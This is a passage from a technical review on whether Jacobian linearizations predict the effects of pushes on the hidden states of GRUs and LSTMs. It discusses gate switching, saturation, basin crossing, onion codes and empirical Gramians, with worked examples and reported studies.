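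The principal components show whether using the derivatives works better than using variance alone, and the random directions provide a baseline. Only the least observable directions can reveal an effect where the linear theory predicts none. The smallest pushes serve as a check on the code, because the ratio of actual to predicted effect should approach 1 as the pushes shrink, wherever the predicted effect isn't zero.

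Testing both signs separates two kinds of error. Half the difference between the effects of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ contains the linear and cubic terms. The average of the two effects cancels those terms and leaves mainly the quadratic one. The toy network with $b = +1$ shows why testing both signs is useful. The table gives the total effect on the output over a horizon of one step. For $h_2$, the prediction is exact at every size.

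| Size of push | Predicted, $h_3$ | Actual, $h_3$ | Predicted and actual, $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +1.98 | +1.92 | +1 |
| −0.1 | −1.98 | −1.99 | −1 |
| +0.5 | +9.9 | +7.0 | +5 |
| −0.5 | −9.9 | −8.2 | −5 |
| +1 | +19.8 | +8.7 | +10 |
| −1 | −19.8 | −10.6 | −10 |

At a size of 0.5, the predicted effect of $h_3$ is clearly too large, but the ranking of the two units is still right. The ranking is wrong at +1 but right at −1, so someone who tested only negative pushes would have concluded that it is reliable up to a size of 1.

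The derivatives can therefore do well at one of three tasks and badly at another: predicting the next state, predicting how much an intervention changes the output, and ranking directions by their effect. For example, $h_1$ accounts for 99% of the toy network's variance, so a model that predicts $h_1$ perfectly and always predicts the average for $h_2$ would explain 99% of the variance of the state and none of the variance of the output. Each task needs its own score, such as the error relative to the true state for the first, the error relative to the true effect for the second, and the rank correlation across directions for the third.

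For a language model, the change in log-probabilities is a better measure of an intervention's effect than the chosen word, which changes only when another word becomes more probable. The runs with and without the intervention should also receive the same later words, because the derivatives are computed with those words held fixed.

### Predicting the next state

Smith and colleagues made the most direct comparison of linearizations in a gated network. They trained a 100-unit GRU to remember three bits and a 128-unit vanilla RNN to add up one of two noisy inputs, depending on the context. Trials lasted 25 steps. For the standard method, they found the fixed and slow points of each trained network and predicted each new state from the Jacobians at the nearest point. They had to supply the true previous state at every step because when the method ran on its own predictions, errors accumulated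 and the trajectory diverged.

Their alternative is the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS), which learns where to linearize while the RNN is still in training. It has its own state $a$ and a small additional network $E$ that chooses an expansion point $e$ from the current state:

$$a(t+1) - e = J^{\text{rec}}(e)\,(a(t) - e) + J^{\text{inp}}(e)\,(x(t) - x^*), \qquad e = E(a(t)).$$

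The Jacobians are the RNN's, evaluated at $e$ and a reference input $x^*$. Training rewards both systems for solving the task and adds two penalties. One is the squared distance that the RNN would move from $e$ in one step, which pushes $e$ towards a fixed point. The other is the squared distance between $a$ and the RNN's state $h$. After training, the switching system can run a whole trial without being given the RNN's true states.

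The table shows the error relative to the length of the true state, as a mean and standard deviation over ten trainings.

| Network and task | Standard method, one step at a time | JSLDS, whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 100-unit GRU, three-bit memory | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| 128-unit vanilla RNN, context-dependent sum | 0.385 ± 0.038 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

JSLDS did much better although it had the harder task. The standard method's errors were far above the roughly 10% that the sentiment study found for an LSTM, so even one-step accuracy varies greatly between networks.

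However, the two columns describe different networks. Joint training changed how the GRU solved the memory task. The ordinary GRU had stable fixed points with saddles between them, while the jointly trained one had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from an ordinary GRU's weights, its fixed points changed in the same way. Part of the improvement therefore comes from making the network easier to linearize, which doesn't help someone analysing an existing one. In the vanilla RNN, joint training left the arrangement of fixed points much the same, so a better choice of expansion points may explain more of the gain there.

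The inputs may also contribute to the standard method's error in the memory task. The method linearized around zero input, but each of the three channels was zero at only a third of the steps, so all three were zero at about one step in 27. Linearizing along the network's own trajectory avoids this problem, so the 29% error is weak evidence about how well trajectory Jacobians would predict an intervention.

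JSLDS might predict some large interventions better than any single linear system, because pushing the state can change the expansion point and therefore the Jacobians. But Smith and colleagues measured errors only on natural trajectories, not after interventions.

They also used JSLDS in a model of 202 neurons recorded while a monkey reached through mazes. The model's generator was a GRU, which JSLDS approximated closely with the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of all 2,296 trials, so a single linear system described the natural activity well. We can't infer from this whether it would also describe activity after a push away from those trajectories, especially in directions where the natural activity hardly varies.

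### Ranking directions

The memory experiment also includes a small test of whether linearization identifies the inputs that flip a bit. At each of the GRU's eight fixed points, the three channels could receive six possible inputs, of which three would flip a stored bit and three would repeat one. Smith and colleagues multiplied the immediate effect of each input, $J^{\text{inp}}x$, by the top nine left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian. In all 48 combinations of fixed point and input, the products were essentially zero if the input should repeat a bit and nonzero if it should flip one.

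These inputs were full-size, so the result is encouraging evidence that local directions can separate relevant from irrelevant changes in a gated network. But training had rewarded the network for being nearly linear, and all the inputs were the same size. The separation into two groups also doesn't show that the size of a product predicts the size of an effect.

Li and colleagues tested directions by intervening on the hidden state itself. Their GRU navigated a 10 × 10 maze while seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around it. Starting with an empty memory, it most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. They copied in the hidden state of an agent that had already settled, either whole or with some directions randomized:

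| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Whole state of a settled agent | about 50 steps |
| Only the chosen directions kept, all others randomized | about 50 steps |
| Only the chosen directions randomized, all others kept | about 250 steps |

The chosen directions thus carried most of what the agent needed. They came from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of hidden-state coordinates that correlate most strongly with features of the route. CCA doesn't use a Jacobian, so the experiment doesn't test linearization, but it does provide a baseline for comparison, since directions found from correlations alone can sometimes be the ones the agent needs.

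Li and colleagues first reduced the hidden states with PCA, so they chose among high-variance directions. They did not randomize an equal number of other high-variance directions, which would have shown whether selecting by correlation with behaviour added anything beyond selecting by variance. They also tested only one architecture on one task and did not vary the size of the intervention.

Hasani and colleagues isolated each cell of a trained LSTM, fed it a step or a sine wave, and ranked the cells by how much their output changed. They then removed cells one at a time from 128-cell networks trained on four datasets. Removing cells with stronger responses did more damage in the networks for handwritten digits and atmospheric CO₂, but in a network for protein structure, the damage was about the same for all cells.

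An isolated cell has no connections to other cells, so its response leaves out most of the paths that the full Jacobian includes. Hasani and colleagues also compared smoothed trends and did not report how well the ranking predicted the damage from removing each cell. Their results suggest that a rough local measure can identify important LSTM cells in some networks, but they did not test combinations of cells or pushes at a single step.

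Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) studied ungated networks in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, ranking parts of the weight matrix instead of directions of the state. They define an operative dimension as a component of the recurrent weights whose removal strongly changes the local dynamics. On several neuroscience tasks, networks matched their original performance with a weight matrix rebuilt from a few of these dimensions. A local measure therefore identified the weight components the networks needed over whole trials, even though each removal was a finite change.

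This ranking succeeds, but for a different kind of intervention. Removing part of the weights alters every later update, while a push changes the state once and leaves the update rule unchanged. A component can also matter because the network's activity constantly drives it, and then the ranking reflects controllability as well as observability.

### Predicting the effect on the output

No published study appears to have compared predicted and actual changes in a trained GRU's or LSTM's output across interventions of different sizes. Existing intervention studies each lack part of this test. Giulianelli and colleagues corrected an LSTM's verb agreement but did not predict how large the effect would be, and Eisen and colleagues steered a network without gates.

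In a more relevant test, Li and colleagues added random vectors to the hidden states of trained agents at a single step, in mazes and in a range of video games. In most cases the state soon returned to its loop. In two games with many moving opponents or prey, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, it sometimes wandered for much longer. A fast return limits how long an added vector can affect the agent's actions, but it does not show which vectors affect them most before the return. Li and colleagues also had no linear prediction to compare with the outcome.

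The missing experiment would take little compute by current standards, because a GRU with 256 units can process thousands of altered sequences at once and backpropagation already provides the predictions. The most informative network to test first would be one whose fixed points and slow modes are already known, such as a sentiment classifier. If its selection vectors predicted the effects of small pushes well and those of larger ones badly, the size at which they began to fail would show how much of the linear analysis applies to the edits people actually make.

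## How do saturation and gating make the linear prediction fail?

A finite push moves the network to states where its derivatives may be quite different, so the linear prediction can be wrong in two ways. It can produce a false positive, which is a direction with a large predicted effect that a real push doesn't produce, or a false negative, which is a direction ranked as irrelevant even though a real push along it changes the output. Testing the top-ranked directions reveals the false positives, but false negatives tend to stay hidden because few people test the directions at the bottom of a ranking.

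### Saturated units

Suppose the total input to a tanh unit is 4. The unit's value is 0.9993 and its slope is 0.0013, so the linear prediction is that a push of −4 on the input will change the value by −0.005. The actual change is −0.999, nearly 190 times as much, so the prediction is a false negative. If the total input is 0 instead, the slope is 1 and the linear prediction is that a push of 3 will raise the value by 3. This is a false positive, because tanh can't exceed 1 and the value rises by only 0.995.

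Together, the two errors can reverse the ranking of two units by importance. Suppose the output is 10 times the activation of a unit with total input 4, plus 0.1 times the activation of a unit with total input 0. If we lower one unit's input by 4, the derivatives predict that the output changes by −0.054 for the first unit and −0.4 for the second, so the second seems about seven times as important. The actual changes are −9.99 and −0.10, so the first unit is 100 times as important.

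Saturated units often store information. A tanh unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 4 can store one bit because it has two stable states, +0.9993 and −0.9993, where its total input is about 4 or −4. Rehmer and Kroll, in *The effect of the forget gate on bifurcation boundaries and dynamics*, derive the slope at such a fixed point $h^*$ as $(1-h^{*2})\,w$, where $w$ is the weight, which gives about 0.005 here. Resetting the unit to 0 erases the bit, because the unit then stays at 0, but the linearization predicts that it will recover almost completely within one step. A larger weight would make the bit more robust to small disturbances and bring the slope even closer to zero.

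### A gate that switches

When a gate switches, it changes the rule that the rest of the unit follows. Take a one-unit GRU whose candidate is saturated at −1:

$$h' = (1-z)\,h - z, \qquad z = \sigma(20(0.5-h)),$$

where $h'$ is the next state. When $h$ is well above 0.5, the update gate $z$ is shut and the unit keeps its value. When $h$ is well below 0.5, the gate is open and −1 overwrites the value. At $h=1$ the gate is at 0.00005 and the state falls by only 0.00009 per step, so this is a slow point. The only exact fixed point is at −1. The Jacobian at $h=1$ is 1.002, which means that a push should keep almost exactly its original size.

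| Push from $h=1$ | Predicted next state | Actual next state | Steps until the state is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 1.000 | about 570 |
| −0.1 | 0.900 | 0.899 | about 85 |
| −0.2 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 15 |
| −0.4 | 0.599 | 0.409 | 2 |
| −0.6 | 0.399 | −0.833 | 1 |

The push of −0.6 moves the state below 0.5, so the gate opens to 0.88 and the candidate overwrites most of the old value. The Jacobian's term for the gate's response is proportional to the sigmoid's slope, which is only 0.00005 at $h=1$.

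The push of −0.1 is more troubling because the error starts small, at only 0.0004 after one step, and then grows. The push makes the gate about seven times as open as before, so the state falls a little faster, and each fall opens the gate further. After about 85 steps the state drops to −1. The linear prediction for the difference between the two runs is then −0.12, but the true difference is about −2. A push small enough for a horizon of ten steps can therefore be far too large for one of 100, and no single size is safe for all horizons.

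The unaltered run eventually falls too, after about 570 steps, and the two runs are then equal again. The push of −0.1 would therefore appear to have a modest effect over a horizon of 50 steps, a huge effect over 200, and no effect if measured only at step 600.

The same gate produces false positives near its switching point. At $h=0.5$ the gate is half open, its slope is at its maximum, and the Jacobian is 8. For a push of +0.5, the linear prediction is an increase of 4 in the next state. The actual increase is only 1.25, because the gate shuts partway through the push and can't close any further.

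### Products of gate and content

In an LSTM, the input gate $i$ multiplies the candidate $q$ before the result enters the cell state. If an intervention changes both, the product changes by

$$\Delta(iq) = q\,\Delta i + i\,\Delta q + \Delta i\,\Delta q.$$

The Jacobian accounts for the first two terms but not the third. Suppose one unit of the hidden output drives the gate $i$, another drives the candidate $q$, and both $i$ and $q$ are 0.01. An edit that raises only $i$ to 0.99 adds just 0.0098 to the cell state, because the candidate is near zero. Raising only $q$ to 0.99 also adds 0.0098, because the gate is nearly closed. Raising both adds 0.98, 50 times the sum of the separate effects.

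Neither the Jacobian nor trial pushes along single units would find this. Testing every pair of units would, but a state with 256 coordinates has 32,640 pairs, and the relevant directions may not align with single units. The linear prediction can also overestimate a change. If $i$ and $q$ both start at 0.99 and an edit lowers both to 0.01, the linear prediction is −1.94 but the actual change is −0.98, because the prediction counts the same loss twice, once for removing the content and once for shutting the gate.

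One of the two changes can also come from a later input. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (2026) contains a one-unit example in which an input determines whether the unit will store the next one. The update is

$$x(k) = x(k-1) + \sigma(x(k-1))\,(u(k) - x(k-1)),$$

so the state $x$ sets its own gate. Let the state start at −10, where the gate is at 0.00005 and ordinary inputs have almost no effect. A special trigger input of about 3.3 million gets past the nearly shut gate and moves the state to 138, which opens the gate completely. The next input, say −22, replaces the state. At −22 the gate is at about $3\times10^{-10}$, so the unit holds that value, and even a second trigger moves it by less than 0.001.

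The derivative of the state with respect to the input is therefore 0.00005 at the start, practically 1 just after the trigger, and practically 0 from then on. From a linearization at the starting state, one would conclude that the unit can't store ordinary inputs. The construction proves that a single unit can work this way. We can't infer much from it about what training produces, because its trigger is so large, but trained networks do something similar with ordinary words.

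### Words that change the effect of later words

A line attractor alone can't explain how a sentiment classifier handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo explain the rest in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They began with an artificial language whose words had values from −2 to 2. One modifier word doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the sign of the next four values. A GRU learned to output the running total.

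In this GRU, each modifier moved the state off the line attractor, and the state stayed off it for as long as the modifier applied, one step for the first and four for the second. If $h^{\text{mod}}$ is the displaced state and $w$ the readout weights, the linear estimate of what the next word $x$ does to the output is

$$w^\top J^{\text{inp}}(h^{\text{mod}}, 0)\,x.$$

On average, this estimate was about 92% of the true effect. Its accuracy depended on computing the input Jacobian at the displaced state. If the Jacobian is computed on the line instead, the same formula gives the word's unmodified value, which has the wrong sign after a negation.

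Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of modifiers for a GRU trained on Yelp reviews, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian for the word after it. Most changed it very little. The few that changed it a lot included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two dimensions accounted for 96% of the variance in the displacements these words caused. The state returned to the line with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words along the two dimensions.

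Any analysis at a fixed point with zero input would probably miss this plane, because the plane is orthogonal to the line attractor, which is aligned with the readout, and displacements in the plane fade within a few words. PCA would miss it too, because it lies outside the two leading principal components of the hidden states. But when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in this plane at every step, the network stopped handling modifiers properly, though it still added up sentiment words.

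A sum of three terms, each a fixed matrix multiplied by the state's displacement along one direction, captured 98% of the change in the input Jacobian, and a single term captured 83%. The effect of a word after a modifier is thus approximately a product of the displacement and the word, much like the product of gate and content. A word-counting model with added modifier effects that fade in the same way classified 95.6% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.6% without those effects and 95.8% for the GRU.

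Linearizing along the trajectory avoids part of this problem. The recurrent Jacobian at the step where "bad" arrives is evaluated with "bad" as the input, so it includes the first-order effect of a displacement on the response to that word. The modifier plane can therefore rank high in a Gramian computed on "not bad", while it would rank low in one computed on a text in which no sentiment word follows for ten words. Both rankings would be correct for their own texts.

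Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the same mechanism in an LSTM and a similar one in an update-gate RNN. The vanilla RNN had no clear modifier plane and hardly distinguished "awful" from "not awful". They suspect that a vanilla RNN could in principle use the same mechanism but is harder to train.

### Crossing into another basin

A stable point's basin of attraction is the set of states from which the network settles at that point. A push that crosses the basin's boundary has a permanent effect, as in the three-bit memory network, no matter how quickly the linearization predicts the effect will fade.

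The update $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t))$ has stable fixed points at 0.9575 and −0.9575 and an unstable one at 0, which is the boundary between the states that settle at each. The slope at the stable points is 0.17, so the linearization predicts that any push will shrink about sixfold at every step. But a push of −1.0 from the upper point carries the state across the boundary, and it settles at −0.9575, a permanent change of −1.9. The prediction can also fail badly when the state doesn't cross the boundary. A push of −0.9 eventually fades, but the state moves slowly near the unstable point, so after three steps the difference is still −0.54, where the linearization predicts −0.004.

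At the unstable point, the linearization instead overestimates the effect of a push. The slope there is 2, so under the linear approximation a push of 0.01 would grow to about 10 in ten steps. It actually stops growing at 0.96, because the state has reached the upper stable point.

In more than one dimension, the direction of a push matters as well as its length. If a straight boundary passes midway between two stable points, at 30 degrees to the line joining them, the shortest push across it is half as long as the push needed when aiming straight at the other point. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) demonstrated this in a three-unit GRU trained to store two bits, which had four stable points. From the same starting state, a push aimed across the nearest boundary reached a different memory, while a push of equal size aimed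 at that memory's stable point did not. In a 64-unit vanilla RNN that stored one bit, the shortest push across the boundary was also shorter than the push needed when aiming straight at the other stable point.

If a push along the difference between two stored states fails to change a memory, a push in another direction may still change it easily. The left eigenvector at the saddle is a reliable guide only near the saddle, because the boundary between the states may bend farther away. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) traced one such boundary in a 15-dimensional network and found that it consisted of several different segments. A boundary may also contain no fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak built a two-dimensional system in which the boundary between two stable cycles is an unstable cycle.

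### The fixed points of small GRUs

Even a very small GRU can have many basins. In *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021) mapped how continuous-time GRUs with one or two units can behave without input. A one-unit GRU has three possible arrangements: a single stable point, two stable points with an unstable one between them, or a stable point plus a half-stable one, which attracts the state from one side and repels it on the other.

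At a half-stable point, a push to the attracting side fades, while a push to the other side carries the state to the stable point. The linearization predicts that both pushes will persist unchanged, so it overestimates the lasting effect of the first and underestimates that of the second. If a small change in the weights removes the half-stable point, a region of slow movement, called a ghost, remains in its place.

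Two separate units with two stable points each give nine fixed points, of which four are stable, four are saddles and one is unstable in every direction. When the units influence each other, Jordan and colleagues found up to 11 fixed points, which could serve as a memory with five states. They also found stable cycles, in which the state keeps rotating around an unstable point. The eigenvalues at that point correctly predict that the state will spiral outward after a small push, but not that the spiral will stop growing at the cycle.

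Jordan and colleagues set the update gate aside when they classified these arrangements, since it multiplies the speed of the state by a positive factor. For one unit this is exact: the gate can slow the state down but can't reverse its direction. With several units, the gates still leave every fixed point where it is, but unequal gates can change its stability. Suppose that a two-unit GRU has a fixed point at zero, fully open reset gates and the candidate weights

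$$W_q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest eigenvalue magnitude is below 1 when both update gates are at 0.1 or both are at 0.3, so pushes fade. With the first gate at 0.3 and the second at 0.1, the magnitude is 1.08 and pushes grow. An input that shifts one gate can therefore change which pushes last, even if the fixed point doesn't move.

### Information stored by magnitude

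So far, each stored quantity has had its own direction, and the errors concerned how strongly a push along it acts. But a network can also store several quantities along the same direction at different scales. Suppose that a single number $h$ stores three signs, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, each +1 or −1:

$$h = s_1 + 0.3\,s_2 + 0.09\,s_3.$$

The three signs can be decoded from $h$ in order. The first, $s_1$, is the sign of $h$, $s_2$ is the sign of $h - s_1$, and $s_3$ is the sign of $h - s_1 - 0.3\,s_2$. If all three are positive, $h$ is 1.39. A push of −0.05 changes none of them, −0.18 reverses only the third, −0.6 reverses only the second, and −2 reverses only the first. Under a linear prediction, a larger push would change the same outputs by more, but here the size of the push determines which output changes.

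In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found evidence for a similar scheme in trained GRUs. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeated them, with each output fed back as the next input. The smallest network, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more units made almost no errors.

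Csordás and colleagues then tried three kinds of edit to the final hidden state, each meant to make the network repeat a different sequence. The first copied the contents of a linear subspace from another run, on the assumption that each position in the sequence has its own subspace. The second did the same for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The third added the difference between two learned symbol vectors, multiplied by a scale that depended on the position. The table shows how often the network repeated the intended sequence.

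| Units | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the scaled edits worked. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network must remove the largest layer before it can read the next. After the network outputs the first symbol, it receives that symbol as input and subtracts it, which leaves the second symbol as the largest component. Linear and feedforward probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once from the final state.

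The update gates help explain the difference between small and large networks. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates closed gradually and together over the sequence, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In the 1,024-unit GRU, the gates of different units closed sharply at different times, which kept each symbol fixed in its own part of the state.

However, the scaled edit had a separate scale for each unit, and these scales could decay at different rates. The edit's direction and length could therefore both change with position, so the high accuracy doesn't prove that magnitude alone carries the position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt with results from a 128-unit LSTM encoder, trained together with a decoder to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of speech sounds.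 The change that each sound caused in the state became smaller at later positions, as in the onion scheme, but the direction of this change also differed more between positions that were farther apart.

Momeni and colleagues therefore added a rotation that increases steadily with position. Edits based on this "spiral" worked better than those based on the original onion formula or on separate subspaces, and a control experiment indicated that the gain came from the rotation rather than the extra parameters. The edits failed more often when the intended result broke the sound patterns of English, so their success depends on the patterns the network learned as well as on where the symbol is stored.

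Rotation helps the linear analysis because positions with different directions are easier to separate. A pure magnitude code is the worst case. A Gramian may correctly rank the symbol directions as output-relevant, but its eigenvectors can't show that a short push along one of them edits a late symbol and a long push edits an early one. It is unclear how common such codes are. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on one artificial task, and they note that onion storage suits reading a sequence back in order but not looking up arbitrary items.

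### Gates that stay open or shut

Gates can also make a network more linear. In an LSTM without peepholes, a push on the cell state $c$ alone changes the next cell state by exactly the forget gate $f$ times the push, however large the push is. The response becomes nonlinear only when the altered cell state changes the hidden output, which then affects the gates and the candidate. If the gates and candidate hardly change, the response stays nearly linear for many steps.

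The LSTM's hidden output is still a nonlinear function of its cell state $c$, which passes through a tanh. With the output gate open, raising $c$ from 3 to 5 changes the hidden output by only 0.005. The cell state can therefore carry the full push forward while the output barely changes, until forgetting brings $c$ back to the steep part of the tanh.

A shut gate's recurrent weights and total input determine how large a push can be before the gate stops protecting the prediction. If the weights are the vector $w$ and the total input is $a$, a push $\varepsilon v$ changes the total input to $a + \varepsilon\,w^\top v$, and the gate stays below 0.01 as long as this sum is below −4.6. In the one-unit GRU, the total input at $h=1$ is −10 and a push of −0.1 raises it by 2, so the limit is a push of about −0.27. A push of any size at right angles to $w$ leaves the gate unchanged at the next update.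 If the state feeds back into the gate, the limit is tighter over longer horizons, since a push of −0.2 opened the gate after 15 steps.

Can and colleagues used the same simplification for untrained LSTMs. When the forget gates are completely saturated and act as switches, the terms that contain their slopes drop out of the Jacobian. Its spectral radius should then not depend on $a_f$, which sets how strongly the forget gates respond to the hidden state. But in simulations with finite $a_f$, the radius still grew as $a_f$ increased. Some gates in a large network are always partway through switching, and their slopes can matter even if most gates are saturated.

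Among trained networks, the 1,024-unit GRU of Csordás and colleagues is probably the best example of gates that help. Its gates depended on the position in the sequence and not on which symbols arrived, so replacing one symbol's contents with another's left the gates unchanged, and edits in fixed linear subspaces succeeded 100% of the time. Because these edits replaced whole symbols, they show that a gated network can respond simply to large changes that don't move its gates. Csordás and colleagues didn't compute Jacobians, however, so the result doesn't establish that derivatives would have found those subspaces.

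### Warning signs

An experimenter can measure signs of most of these failures by running the network with and without the push, but each check in the table misses some failures.

| Check | A failure it reveals | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every gate in the two runs | A push of −0.6 opens the one-unit GRU's gate from 0.00005 to 0.88 | A saturated tanh unit in a network without gates |
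| Compare the slopes before and after the push | Moving a tanh unit's total input from 4 to 0 raises its slope from 0.0013 to 1 | Moving it from −4 to 4 leaves the slope at 0.0013 but changes the value by 2 |
| Push with both signs | At a total input of 4, pushes of −4 and +4 change the value by −0.999 and +0.0007 | At a total input of 0, pushes of −3 and +3 have equal and opposite effects, both a third of the prediction |
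| Halve the push | At a total input of 0, a push of 1.5 has 91% of the effect of a push of 3 | In the one-unit GRU, pushes of −0.05 and −0.1 look proportional after one step, but the second flips the state after 85 |
| Make two edits separately and together | Raising $i$ and $q$ together has 50 times the summed effect of raising each alone | Any failure along a single direction |

Computing the slopes at a few points along the push, as well as at its end, detects the unit that moves from −4 to 4. The gates need checking at every step up to the horizon, because in the one-unit GRU the first step after a push of −0.1 looks harmless. Checking the unaltered run for slow drift also helps, because a small push is enough to make a state that is already moving towards a switch reach it much sooner.

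A large change in a gate makes the prediction fail only if a later output depends on the unit that the gate controls. Multiplying each gate's change by the content it controls and by the output's sensitivity to that unit shows whether this happens. In the one-unit GRU, the push of −0.6 opens the gate by 0.88 where the candidate and the state differ by 1.4. The product of these two numbers, 1.23, is almost exactly the error in the predicted next state.

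## What can be used when one linearization is not enough?

When the derivatives at the starting state don't identify the output-relevant directions, several methods can use information from more than one state. They differ in which states they use, how much compute they need and what they guarantee.

### Averaging the Jacobian along the push

For a push $\delta$ of any size, the change in the next hidden state is exactly

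$$F(h+\delta,x) - F(h,x) = \left[\int_0^1 J^{\text{rec}}(h+s\delta,\,x)\,ds\right]\delta.$$

The matrix in brackets is the recurrent Jacobian averaged along the straight path from the old state to the new one. If the total input to a tanh unit moves from 4 to 0, the mean slope along the path is 0.250, and multiplying it by −4 gives the true change of −0.999. The slope is 0.0013 at the start and 0.071 at the midpoint, so using the midpoint slope would still give less than a third of the change. Averaging the midpoint slopes of two equal pieces of the path gives 0.215, and four pieces give 0.249.

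For small pushes, the midpoint slope is more accurate than the starting slope because its error grows with the cube of the push size instead of the square. It is less reliable when a gate switches. In the one-unit GRU with a nearly shut update gate, a push of −0.6 from $h=1$ has a starting slope of 1.00, a midpoint slope of 1.58 and a mean slope of 3.06.

The same identity holds for an output several steps later, with the gradient of that output in place of the Jacobian. But every push has its own average, so the average for one push doesn't predict the effect of another. Rerunning the network with a push applied is a simpler way to learn its effect.

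The average is more useful for explaining why a prediction failed. The GRU's Jacobian is a sum of terms, and averaging each term separately shows how much each contributes to the true change. For the push of −0.6, the next state changes by −1.83, with −0.49 from retention and −1.34 from the update gate. Evaluated at the starting state, the update-gate term gave only −0.001.

### Empirical Gramians

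An empirical Gramian replaces derivatives with the measured effects of finite pushes. Moore had already built Gramians from the simulated responses of linear systems, and Lall, Marsden and Glavaski (2002), in *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction*, extended the idea to nonlinear ones. To apply it to a recurrent network, push the state along each coordinate axis $i$ by each of $m$ sizes $d_l$, with both signs among them, and rerun the network. If $\Delta y_{li}(k)$ is the change in the output $k$ steps later, the empirical observability Gramian has the entries

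$$\widehat W_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^{m}\frac{1}{d_l^2}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\Delta y_{li}(k)^\top \Delta y_{lj}(k).$$

For a linear network, the empirical Gramian equals the ordinary one whatever the size of the pushes. For a nonlinear network, it includes the effects of any saturation and gate switching the pushes cause. *Nonlinear Model Reduction in Power Systems* (2016) recommends empirical Gramians because they cover a chosen region, while linearized Gramians describe only the neighbourhood of one operating point.

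The result therefore depends on the sizes. The table shows the diagonal entries for two units of the three-unit toy network, with $b=+1$ and a horizon of one step.

| Size of the pushes | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100 | 392 |
| ±0.1 | 100 | 382 |
| ±0.5 | 100 | 231 |
| ±1 | 100 | 94 |
| ±3 | 100 | 11 |

Pushes of ±1 or more reverse the ranking. Averaging over several sizes can hide this, because dividing by $d_l^2$ gives a tiny push as much weight as a large one. The *emgr* software package for empirical Gramians (Himpe, 2016) offers several preset sequences of sizes. With a largest push of 1, its evenly spaced sequence (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) gives $h_3$ a value of 202, and its logarithmic sequence (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) gives 315, but a push of size 1 alone gives only 94. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) recommends sizes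 that reflect the system's operating region. Someone studying edits should use the sizes of those edits and compute a separate Gramian for each size.

The original definition subtracts each output's average over time before squaring. This is harmless in a stable linear system, where the average tends to zero, but it would invalidate the analysis of a network with a line attractor. If a push permanently changes the output by 1, the average is also 1, and subtracting it leaves zero. The formula above avoids this by subtracting the output of the unaltered run instead.

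Pushing one coordinate at a time also misses the effects of pushing several together. In the LSTM example where an edit raises both the input gate and the candidate, the Gramian built from separate edits underestimates the energy of the joint edit by a factor of 2,500. Lall and colleagues' definition allows rotated sets of axes, and such a set could include the joint direction. Himpe's software uses only the original axes and their negatives, which he considers sufficient for many practical purposes.

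The theory gives little assurance for nonlinear systems. *Balanced Reduction of Nonlinear Control Systems in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (2010) notes that the balancing theory behind Lall and colleagues' method assumes a linear system, although the method reduced some nonlinear ones effectively. In the documentation of a later version of the software, *emgr* (2022), its developer, Himpe, concludes from a decade of work that the approach "typically gives an acceptable approximate answer". He also warns that the results are workable only if the operating region has a single steady state. In a network that stores three bits, this condition would exclude every push that flips a bit.

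Condon and Ivanov report a less favourable result in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems*. They reduced a model of a nonlinear 30-node circuit to three dimensions. Gramians from the linear part of the model gave an error of 0.026, while empirical Gramians averaged over eight pulse sizes gave 0.075. Some pulse sizes, such as 0.20 and 0.22, made the reduced model unstable when used alone. The choice of sizes may partly explain these results, since the largest pulse was about eight times the total input in the test. The test also provides little evidence about interventions on the state, because Condon and Ivanov used an approximation of the circuit that is linear whenever the input is zero, so only the controllability Gramian depended on the pulse size.

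### Balancing state and gradient covariance

In *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022) object that the number of simulations needed for an empirical Gramian grows with the number of state coordinates. Suppose the outputs depend linearly on only three directions of a 256-dimensional state. With fewer than 256 trial pushes, infinitely many three-dimensional subspaces fit the measured outputs equally well, and with 253 or fewer, some of these subspaces are as far apart as subspaces can be. The gradients of three randomly weighted sums of the outputs are almost always enough to find the right subspace.

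Their method therefore uses gradients, but samples them at many states along the system's trajectories. It combines two matrices:

$$W_x = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top], \qquad W_g = \mathbb{E}[S^\top S],$$

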